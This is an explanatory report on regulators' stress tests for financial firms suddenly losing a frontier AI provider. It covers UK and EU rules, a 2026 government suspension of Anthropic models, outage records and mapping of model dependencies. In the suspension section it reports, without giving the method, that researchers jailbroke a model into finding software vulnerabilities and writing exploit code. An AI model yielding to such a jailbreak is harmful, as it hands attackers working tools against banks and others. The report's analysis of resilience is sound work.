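# Supervisory Stress Tests for the Sudden Loss of a Frontier AI Provider

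## What a supervisory stress test for losing an AI provider is

A supervisory stress test for losing an AI provider is an exercise in which a financial regulator tells firms to suppose that they have suddenly lost access to a frontier AI provider's models and to work through the consequences. The regulator wants to learn which financial services would stop, and for how long. Banks, insurers, payment companies and exchanges increasingly run parts of their work on AI models that they do not own. Frontier AI providers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. Access can end without warning, as it did in June 2026, when a suspension cut customers off worldwide for 19 days.

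The event can be a model loss or a provider loss. In a model loss, one model becomes unavailable while the provider's others keep running, and a customer may be able to switch to one of those under the same contract. In a provider loss, all of the provider's models become unavailable at once, and the customer has to find another supplier or do without.

### How a firm reaches a frontier model

Some firms buy access directly from the AI company. The firm's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and the answer comes back. The firm has no copy of the model that it could run itself. Other firms buy the same model through a cloud company. Amazon, for instance, sells Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers. In many cases, a firm instead licenses a call-centre platform, document checker or coding tool that another software company has built on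 a frontier model. The firm may then have no contract with the AI provider, and may not know which one it is.

Which failures reach a firm depends on the route by which it gets the model. If the provider's servers break down, a copy of the model on a cloud company's computers may keep running. If the provider withdraws the model, or a government orders it to, the copy becomes unavailable too. Indirect routes also hide dependence. A bank that buys fraud screening from one vendor and customer service software from another lists two suppliers, but both products could fail at once if they are built on the same model. Across a few hundred firms, this dependence becomes concentration risk, the danger that many firms will fail together because they rely on the same supplier.

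Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that managers may have "imperfect sight" of third-party models. He cited a survey in which only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up to monitor cross-border financial risks. In an August 2026 letter as chair, he urged firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The letter was mainly about cyberattacks, but this description applies equally to the loss of a provider.

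### Four exercises with similar names

The best-known bank stress tests are tests of capital, the shareholders' funds that absorb losses. The supervisor describes a deep recession, and each bank estimates how much it would lose and whether its capital would still be sufficient. The annexes to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025) give each bank's results as projected losses on loans and on trading. The report covers operational resilience separately, in a section of its chapter on structural changes in the financial system.

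An operational resilience stress test starts from a disruption instead of a recession, and firms have to show whether their services would continue or recover in time. The British version is the Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), called the Cyber Stress Test until 2025. It serves the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks after the stability of the financial system as a whole. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes the exercise as exploratory and voluntary. The Bank invites all systemic firms in rotation, and institutions outside its remit can join as observers and advisers. In the 2024 round, participants supplied data on a hypothetical disruption and discussed in workshops how they would respond.

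A sector exercise is closer to a rehearsal, in which staff from many firms and authorities work through an incident together, deciding as they go whom to call and what to tell the public. The UK's industry-wide version is SIMEX. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings industry and authorities together, simulated a disruption at a global cloud company. The Bank aligned its 2026 CORST with that year's SIMEX.

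A security penetration test examines a single firm's defences. Under CBEST, the Bank's framework for these tests, specialists try to break into a firm's systems using intelligence about real attackers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank is updating CBEST because AI is changing what attackers can do.

Each of these exercises would give a supervisor a different kind of information about a vanished AI provider.

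| Exercise | Typical result | What it would reveal about a provider loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stress test | Projected losses and capital ratios | Very little: a bank could have ample capital and still be unable to process claims or check payments |
| Operational resilience stress test | Which services fail, for how long, and with what effect on the system | The answer to the supervisor's question, if firms know where they use the provider |
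| Sector exercise | Gaps in communication and joint decisions | Whether firms and authorities would notice that they share one problem, and who would act |
| Security penetration test | Weak points an intruder could use | Almost nothing: there is no intruder when a supplier stops answering |

### Important business services and impact tolerances

To judge the result of an operational test, a supervisor needs to know how much disruption is too much. UK rules call this limit an impact tolerance. It is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service, usually stated as a length of time. An important business service is one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten financial stability. The nearest term in DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, is "critical or important function". Mutton told MPs that disruptive events will happen whatever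 anyone does, so the work is to respond, recover and stay within the tolerance.

A hypothetical bank treats sending customers' payments as an important business service. It handles a million payments a day and holds 10,000 of them for a fraud check. A frontier model checks each held payment against the customer's history and clears 9,500. Staff review the other 500, and could review at most 2,000 a day if they worked round the clock. The bank's tolerance is that no payment may be delayed by more than 24 hours.

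Now the model disappears at midnight. All 10,000 payments held each day go to staff, who can clear only 2,000, so the queue grows by 8,000 a day. By six in the morning 2,500 payments have arrived and staff have cleared 500, leaving a full day's work. Every payment held after that will wait too long. The first breach comes at about six the following morning, 30 hours after the loss, although 99% of payments have gone through unaffected. The bank has until then to bring in a fallback (another model, simpler software or extra staff) that can work off the backlog. Its payment system keeps running throughout, so a supervisor who asked only whether the bank's own systems were running would miss the problem.

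The FPC has also set a system-wide tolerance for payments and settlement, which it revised after the 2022 stress test.

The disruption in such a test must be "severe but plausible", meaning worse than routine incidents but still credible. Since June 2026 there has been a precedent for a worldwide loss of access lasting weeks, so a firm would now find it harder to dismiss that scenario as far-fetched.

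### The Treasury Committee's call and the official replies

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), made AI stress tests a public issue. It published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January, after an inquiry lasting most of a year. The MPs accused all three bodies of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the economy to serious harm, Claims Journal reported. They noted that more than three quarters of UK financial firms already used AI, but that figure dates from 2024, before the Bank's latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

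The lawmakers worried that firms might make credit decisions nobody could explain, that algorithmic tailoring might shut out vulnerable customers, and that trading systems might all react in the same way and deepen a crash. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* also reported concern about reliance on a small group of US technology companies. An Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, during the inquiry, illustrated that concern when it knocked Lloyds Banking Group and other companies offline. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, did "not feel confident" that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

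The MPs wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests "to build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks", but did not ask them to simulate the loss of an AI company. To address dependence on AI and cloud companies, the MPs separately recommended that the Treasury designate the major ones as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under direct oversight.

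The Committee published the replies on 16 April. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" label. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable and wrote that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational testing. She added that an AI provider could become a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury replied that existing rules already oblige firms to manage technology risks, including AI, and that it expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026, according to *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The FCA pointed to its rules on consumer protection and senior managers' personal accountability. *Regulators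 reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three held that existing frameworks already cover AI.

Officials had defended that position at the October 2025 hearing. David Geale of the FCA said that firms already relied heavily on third parties, that AI could increase the risk, and that the regulator had tools to deal with it. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, argued that rules that don't name a technology keep working when the technology changes. He added that "technology agnostic is not technology blind" and that stress tests might come to include AI scenarios. Another reason not to hurry, given in Breeden's letter, was that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Mutton had classed about 70% of AI uses as low-impact. But Breeden warned that the risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly.

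The officials' argument that existing rules suffice is a good one for a single firm. A bank that must keep payments within its tolerance must do so whether it loses a data centre or an AI model, so it hardly needs a special rule for AI. The argument is much weaker for the system as a whole. Ten banks may each plan to move to the same second provider, and each plan may look sound to a supervisor who reads it in isolation, but no bank can find out by itself whether that provider could take on all ten at once. Even if the officials are right that the rules suffice, a supervisor may still need a joint exercise to learn whether firms' plans work together.

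### Market shocks and lost suppliers

Breeden listed the FPC's four areas of concern about AI: operational risk from AI service providers, the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core financial decisions, its use in financial markets, and the changing cyber threat. The phrase "AI stress test" can refer to a test of any of these, and people often use it to mean a test of AI in financial markets.

In an AI-driven market shock, the models are still running, and trading agents at different firms read the same news, sell the same assets and push prices down further. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the FPC raised this danger again in November 2026. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario is the natural tool for studying such a shock, since it follows a shock through banks, investors and asset managers together and measures the effect on markets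 and credit. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round, but that the Bank had not decided.

When an AI provider is lost, its models stop running, and the effects are hours of delay, unprocessed claims and unanswered customers. A market scenario would not measure these effects, so the subject belongs with operational testing. However, the operational scenarios that authorities have published have tended to focus on attackers. Breeden's letter mentions two severe but plausible AI scenarios that an industry taskforce had written for firms to use, and both concern criminals using new AI tools.

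### The scenario planned for 2027

The Bank's latest plan has the same emphasis. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated 26 November, the Bank of England committed to including a frontier AI scenario in the 2027 CORST. Business Quarter described it as a test of how firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, including how they would restore their services. Its account includes no scenario in which an AI company's models become unavailable. The outlet's phrase for the subject, "AI-related operational disruption", could be read broadly enough to include one, but as reported, the 2027 test is about AI-enabled attacks.

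Related activity also focuses on cybersecurity. In December 2026 the authorities plan to rehearse coordinating their responses to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents, again with cybersecurity as the theme. The Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which began in July, brings together firms with access to advanced models, regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre to discuss threats and defences. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop drills on AI cyberattacks against banks. This emphasis is reasonable because firms and regulators both see the risk as serious. In his August letter, Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, and in the Bank and FCA's research 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's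 cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

But an attack scenario is a poor substitute for a provider loss, because recovery works differently. A firm recovers from an attack by isolating the damage, repairing its own systems and reconnecting. If it loses its provider, it has nothing to repair and can only wait for someone else's decision or replace the model. A firm might do very well in the 2027 test even if it has never tried to run a service without its AI supplier.

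The 2026 CORST comes closer because the failure is at least outside the firm. Since April 2026, participants have been working through the disruption of a cloud company and other third parties. The Bank of England will publish its thematic findings in summer 2027.

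## How access to a frontier model can end suddenly

Providers often retire old models, and they normally warn customers first. Google Cloud gave about six weeks' notice in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) before it stopped serving xAI's Grok 4.1. However, a published retirement date does not guarantee access until that date. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and customers lost access three days later, although AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date.

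Sudden losses have six main causes: a technical outage, a government order, a provider's decision to withdraw a model for safety reasons, the end or restriction of a contract, a provider's insolvency, and enforcement under AI law. These causes differ in how much warning a firm gets, how much it loses and whether it can expect the model back.

| Cause | Notice | Scope | Duration | Likelihood of return |
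|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | One model, or most of a provider's products | Minutes to hours | Almost certain |
| Government order | Hours in June 2026 | The models the order names, for foreigners or for everyone | 19 days in June 2026, with no fixed limit | Depends on negotiation |
| Provider's safety withdrawal | From none to weeks, as the provider chooses | Usually one model | Until the provider has a fix | Good, though the model may behave differently |
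| Contract termination or regional block | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes none | One customer or one country, often all of the provider's models | Open-ended | Low without new terms |
| Insolvency | Probably weeks or months of visible trouble | All of the provider's models, everywhere | Weeks, or permanent | Depends on finding a buyer |
| Enforcement under AI law | Probably weeks, while the regulator investigates | One model or provider, in one country or bloc | Weeks or months | Fair, if the provider can comply |

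Events in 2026 support the entries for outages, government orders and regional blocks. The others are judgements.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

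*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model but failed, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The two sides dispute what happened in those talks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have averted the order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

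The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living there and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

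Press accounts agree that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes but disagree about when that period began. Axios, citing an Anthropic source, counted from a 1 pm phone call, while The Decoder counted from the letter. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting through its API about once a minute. His log, in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, shows when at least one customer lost access.

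| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and allow 90 minutes, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts the suspension on its status page |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that it is revoking both models |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The API refuses his next request |
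| 10:03 pm | Anthropic logs elevated errors on another model, Claude Opus 4.8 |

Fable 5 kept answering for four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. It stopped about seven and a half hours after the deadline reported by Axios and about three hours after the one reported by The Decoder. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but customers had less warning through official channels. The status entry, copied in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), went up at 1:50 on Saturday morning London time, 69 minutes before the API closed to Willison.

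Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The error message Willison received directed him to Opus 4.8, but IsDown's list of June incidents (2026) shows that Opus 4.8 was having problems four minutes later. The list gives no cause. Users moving from Fable 5 may have overloaded Opus 4.8, but it also had errors on days when nobody had just lost Fable 5.

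Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* wrongly put the return at about 18 June, after six days. On the evening of 18 June, Herrera and Nolan reported that the two sides had still not agreed how the models would return, although an Anthropic executive in Seoul had predicted a return within days. On 23 June, The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) described Anthropic as still explaining the suspension. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the government first allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public lost access for 19.

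Cloud access came back unevenly. Anthropic promised only that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would return as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a test on 1 July that got an answer through one AWS route and errors through two others. A bank whose software used one of the failing routes would have had to change its settings or wait.

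The model also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to block dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging work more often. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised developers to set up a second model for requests that the classifier blocked. A firm that had tested a service on the June version would have had to test it again in July.

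### What the suspension did to banks

The case shows that a government can remove a frontier model worldwide within hours, through every sales channel at once, even when the servers are working normally. It also shows that nationality can determine who regains access first, since US organisations regained Mythos 5 before Glasswing's foreign partners did. This matters to British and European supervisors because their banks might wait longest.

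The loss of Fable 5 is weak evidence of damage. Anthropic's other models kept running, so this was the loss of a model rather than a provider. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too little time for a bank to test it and move an important business service onto it. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the main press accounts name a bank service that stopped.

The suspension is more likely to have affected financial firms through Mythos 5, because Glasswing's first members in April included such firms, which used Anthropic's earlier Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. For any that had moved to Mythos 5, the suspension would have interrupted security work but not payments. Eurozone banks had less to lose. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in July that they already lacked the same security tools because of restrictions on the most capable versions.

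A repeat would probably do more harm, because firms have now had months to build on this line of models. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, has been on general sale through Google Cloud since 9 November. An official told Axios in June that any model at or above the Mythos level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, which should make a surprise after release less likely. The legal basis is also open to challenge. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". But the models would be off while a court decided the question, which would take far longer than 90 minutes.

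### The ordinary outage record

Technical failures are far more frequent and far shorter than suspensions. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that its chat service, claude.ai, had been up for 98.82% of the previous 90 days and its API for 99.17%, equivalent to about 25.5 and 18 hours of downtime. On 26 August, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% and 99.46%, or about 14 and 12 hours.

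The August figures cover a period that includes the whole June suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 430 hours of that period, but Anthropic counted only 12 hours lost on the API. The company's uptime percentage evidently leaves out a model it has deliberately switched off. IsDown's copies of the Anthropic and AWS suspension notices are both labelled "minor". A supervisor who judged providers by their uptime would miss the longest loss of access that year.

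Most incidents end within an hour. In the 90 days to early November, IsDown (2026) counted 35 Claude incidents with a median length of 36 minutes. But errors on the Opus 4.6 model lasted about three and a half hours on 17 February, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), and 5.8 hours on 2 June, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026). Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 166 incidents totalling nearly 277 hours since 18 March, but it appears to add up the full length of every incident, including those that affected a single model.

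An "incident" may also leave a service partly working. IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about one request in ten to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed on 16 June, during the suspension. Software that retried would usually have got an answer. A week later, an 85-minute outage affected several models, and IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) reports failed connections and lost conversations. A firm that had moved from Fable 5 to another Claude model, as Anthropic's error message advised, would have experienced both problems.

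The hypothetical bank from the first section would exceed its 24-hour limit on delayed payments only after 30 hours without the model, and none of these failures lasted that long. A service that can tolerate only an hour or two of disruption would have exceeded its limit several times in 2026. Ordinary outages are therefore a fair test of services whose customers wait for an immediate answer, but a poor test of work that can queue overnight.

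Some customers lose access while the model runs normally for everyone else. On 17 July a mistaken billing requirement made Fable 5 unavailable for 1.2 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). On 7 October Anthropic found that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching a spending limit, Pingoru reports. A bank in that position could see no outage on the status page and waste time looking for a fault in its own systems.

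On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages, the closest that year came to several providers failing together. Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's at 13:30 and ChatGPT's shortly before 15:00, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The Claude incident lasted two hours and 57 minutes (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026), so ChatGPT was failing while Claude was still down. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) put US complaints about ChatGPT at more than 35,000.

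The timing is consistent with Claude's users moving to ChatGPT and overloading it, but none of the companies has said this happened. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" of its own, and the providers have identified no common cause. CircleID's account lists only ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the OpenAI products affected, so a bank whose software called OpenAI's models through the API may have noticed nothing. But a firm that relied on a second provider as a fallback could have had trouble with both on the same afternoon, whether or not one failure caused the other.

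### Contracts, regions and regulators

The one well-documented case of bank staff losing a frontier provider in 2026 resulted from a bank's reading of its contract, not from a failure. In April, Goldman Sachs removed Anthropic's models from the internal AI platform that its Hong Kong bankers used. After consulting Anthropic, the bank had concluded from a strict reading of the contract that staff there should not use any of the company's products, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong, Reuters reported.

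The Hong Kong staff lost their provider while their colleagues elsewhere kept working. The restriction had always been in the contract, so a careful legal review could have found it before anybody relied on the service. International banks are especially exposed to this kind of loss because one contract may serve offices in dozens of countries.

A provider can also cut off a single customer at a government's request. Some weeks before the June suspension, US officials asked Anthropic to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic complied quickly.

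Enforcement under AI law would probably be slower. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it may open a structured dialogue with the provider first. The nearest precedent comes from data protection law. After an order from Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users on 31 March 2023 and restored access on 28 April. Losing a provider for four weeks in one country would severely test a domestic bank but have little effect elsewhere.

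### Insolvency and voluntary withdrawal

An insolvent provider could leave customers with no model to return to. AI companies rent or own many computers, and if a provider could not pay for them, its models would stop. But the models would still be valuable to a buyer, and the cloud companies that already sell them would have both the equipment and a motive to keep them running. Amazon alone has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan reported. The most likely outcome is a rescue or a sale after weeks of bad news, with some disruption while contracts change hands.

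For Anthropic, at least, the evidence suggests that an early collapse is unlikely. It raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, then filed to go public. But a valuation reflects investors' expectations, which can change quickly. Herrera and Nolan called the June export controls an "existential threat" to the company because its rivals could sell their best models while it could not. A long government suspension could therefore make the company insolvent, and a firm might lose one model in the first month and the whole provider some months later.

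Insolvency is more plausible at a small software company that sells a bank a document checker built on a frontier model than at the model's provider. If the software company failed, the bank would lose the document checker even though the model remained available.

It has become easier to imagine a provider withdrawing a model voluntarily. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

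These doubts concern models that banks can't buy yet. If the companies act on them, the next model will be delayed or cancelled, but services that run on today's models will continue. It would take a serious discovery about a model already on sale to cause a withdrawal that hurt banks. In June, when officials thought they had made such a discovery, Anthropic left Fable 5 running until it received a legal order, and argued that recalls on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial reason to resist, as any rival would.

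A partial withdrawal is more likely. Anthropic has promised to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using against banking systems. It could block more requests while keeping the model on sale. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and Anthropic notifies the user. A bank's automated service might treat that reply like any other, and the bank would then be relying on a model it had never tested for the job.

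## Finding out which financial services depend on which provider

A bank needs to know which of its services call an AI provider's models to work out what it would lose without that provider, and a supervisor needs the same information about every firm in a test. UK rules already require banks and insurers to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that support each important business service. A document that names only a software product leaves out the AI model inside it.

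### From service to model

The firm starts its map with services because a list of AI tools would be long and mostly irrelevant. It breaks each important business service into tasks. For payments, these include accepting the instruction, checking the balance, screening for fraud and passing the payment on for settlement. The firm then marks the tasks that call an AI model. For each one, it records the model, its provider, and whether the firm reaches it directly, through a cloud platform or inside another company's software. Finally, it works out what would happen to the service if the model stopped responding.

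The hypothetical bank from the first section, which handles a million payments a day, might fill in its row for fraud alert screening like this, assuming it licenses its screening software from a vendor.

| Column | Entry for fraud alert screening |
|---|---|
| Important business service | Sending customers' payments |
| Impact tolerance | No payment delayed by more than 24 hours |
| Task that calls a model | Checking 10,000 held payments a day against customers' histories |
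| Model and provider | Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic |
| Route | Embedded: the vendor's software calls the model through AWS |
| Effect of a model loss | The vendor could switch to another Claude model, which the bank has not tested |
| Effect of a provider loss | Staff can clear only 2,000 alerts a day, so the first breach comes after about 30 hours |
| Evidence | The vendor's written answer, with its date |

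The model and the route are the hardest entries to verify. When a bank's own software calls a model, its engineers can see where the requests go. Requests from a vendor's computers never cross the bank's network, so the bank has to take the vendor's word or persuade the vendor to switch off the model in a test copy and watch what stops. Most firms seem to take the vendor's word. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in the latest Bank of England and FCA survey, only 24% of firms said they knew their suppliers' AI systems in depth, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Some 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead.

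Estimating the effects of losing a provider takes different knowledge from identifying which model a service uses. An IT department can name the model, but the fraud team knows how many alerts its staff can clear in a day.

Firms also depend on AI providers for work that isn't tied to a single financial service. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that coding and office productivity agents were the most common types in the same survey. If the bank's engineers use a coding agent to repair the payment system, losing the agent's provider would not stop any payments that day, but it would slow the repair of the next unrelated fault. The map needs separate rows for this kind of support work.

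### What DORA's register records

EU supervisors have a head start because DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services, which covers much of what supervisors would ask first in a stress test. In the standard templates, firms record who signed each contract, which company provides the service, what type of service it is and which of the firm's functions it supports. If the function is critical or important, the firm must also record how hard the provider would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists, how serious it would be if the service stopped, and whether it has identified an alternative.

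Firms report their registers to their supervisors every year, and the supervisors pass the data to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The authorities first collected the registers in spring 2025. They then used this data to help decide which ICT providers to designate as critical, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, CNMV.

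The register records contracts, however, and a firm may be several contracts away from the model it relies on. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic lists Anthropic. A bank that uses the same model through AWS lists Amazon, probably as the provider of a cloud platform. The templates' list of service types includes three kinds of cloud service but has no entry for AI models, so a supervisor reading that line would not learn that a frontier model was involved. A bank that licenses fraud software built on the model lists the software vendor.

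The templates do require firms to list the subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting a critical or important function, ranked by their distance from the firm. The hypothetical bank should therefore list its vendor, then Amazon, then Anthropic. In practice, Anthropic could easily be left off. The vendor may never have mentioned it. Amazon runs the model on its own computers, so the bank's lawyers might regard Anthropic as a licensor of software rather than as a subcontractor. And if the bank decides that fraud screening is not critical, because staff could take it over, it doesn't have to list the subcontractors.

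A supervisor who searched every register for Anthropic would therefore find its direct customers and an unknown fraction of its indirect ones. The registers would also not show changes of model, because a firm or its vendor can often switch a service to another model by changing a setting, without changing the contract. The simplest remedy would be a one-off request for firms to name the model and its provider behind each critical or important function.

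### What the published figures count

The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed dependence on a few providers among the main vulnerabilities that AI could worsen, and noted that comprehensive data on what financial firms use was lacking. The Board drew on its members' experience, existing research and meetings with industry rather than a new survey of firms.

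Two years later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". The review's special feature A, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), gathered existing evidence from surveys, banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature cautioned that the surveys could not be compared directly because their definitions, populations and questions differed. The feature also found that institutions could share a risk by using the same technology, even for different tasks. A map therefore has to record the provider behind every task, not just compare firms that do similar things.

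The feature's adoption rate comes from Eurostat and covers businesses of every kind, so it is weak evidence about banks. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a more relevant figure, which ECB president Christine Lagarde gave in a speech on 30 September 2026. That figure covers the euro area's significant banks, the large ones that the ECB supervises directly.

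Britain has more detailed data. The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026, which asked firms about the AI systems they use, how material each one is and whether a third party supplied it. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. The best source for the names of model providers is the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide survey led by the University of Cambridge. It asked firms whose foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) they used.

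| Source | Who answered, and when | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, citing Eurostat | EU enterprises of all kinds, 2025 | Enterprises using at least one AI technology | About 20% |
| The Brussels Times, citing Lagarde | Significant euro area banks, speech of September 2026 | Banks using generative AI | Nearly 90% |
| DIGIT, on the UK survey | 196 UK financial firms, published October 2026 | Firms using AI | 86% |
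| DIGIT, on the UK survey | Same firms | Highly material AI systems that came from third parties | 53%, up from 35% in 2024 |
| DIGIT, on the UK survey | Same firms | Cloud and computing relationships held by the three largest suppliers | 79% |
| Bank of England, earlier survey | UK financial firms, 2024 | Reported model providers accounted for by the three largest | 44% |
| Garvey and colleagues | Financial firms worldwide, published April 2026 | Firms using each company's models | OpenAI 76%, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% |

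None of these figures is the share of services that would stop. The 79% refers to the computers on which models run, and a cloud company can keep working after it loses a model, as AWS did in June. The 44% refers to models, but it dates from 2024, when foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the UK survey. In the 2026 survey, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems.

The worldwide percentages add up to far more than 100, so many firms use several providers. At least a third must use both OpenAI and Google. A bank that writes software with one company's model and screens payments with another's would still lose one of those tasks if either company failed. It can't count on the remaining model as a fallback unless it has tested each model on the other's work.

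### Two ways to measure concentration

Once the map is complete, a supervisor can calculate each provider's loss share, which is the percentage of important services that would lose their main model if that provider failed. The largest loss share shows how bad the failure of a single provider could be. A service that needs models from two providers counts towards both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

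Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10², or 1,000. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

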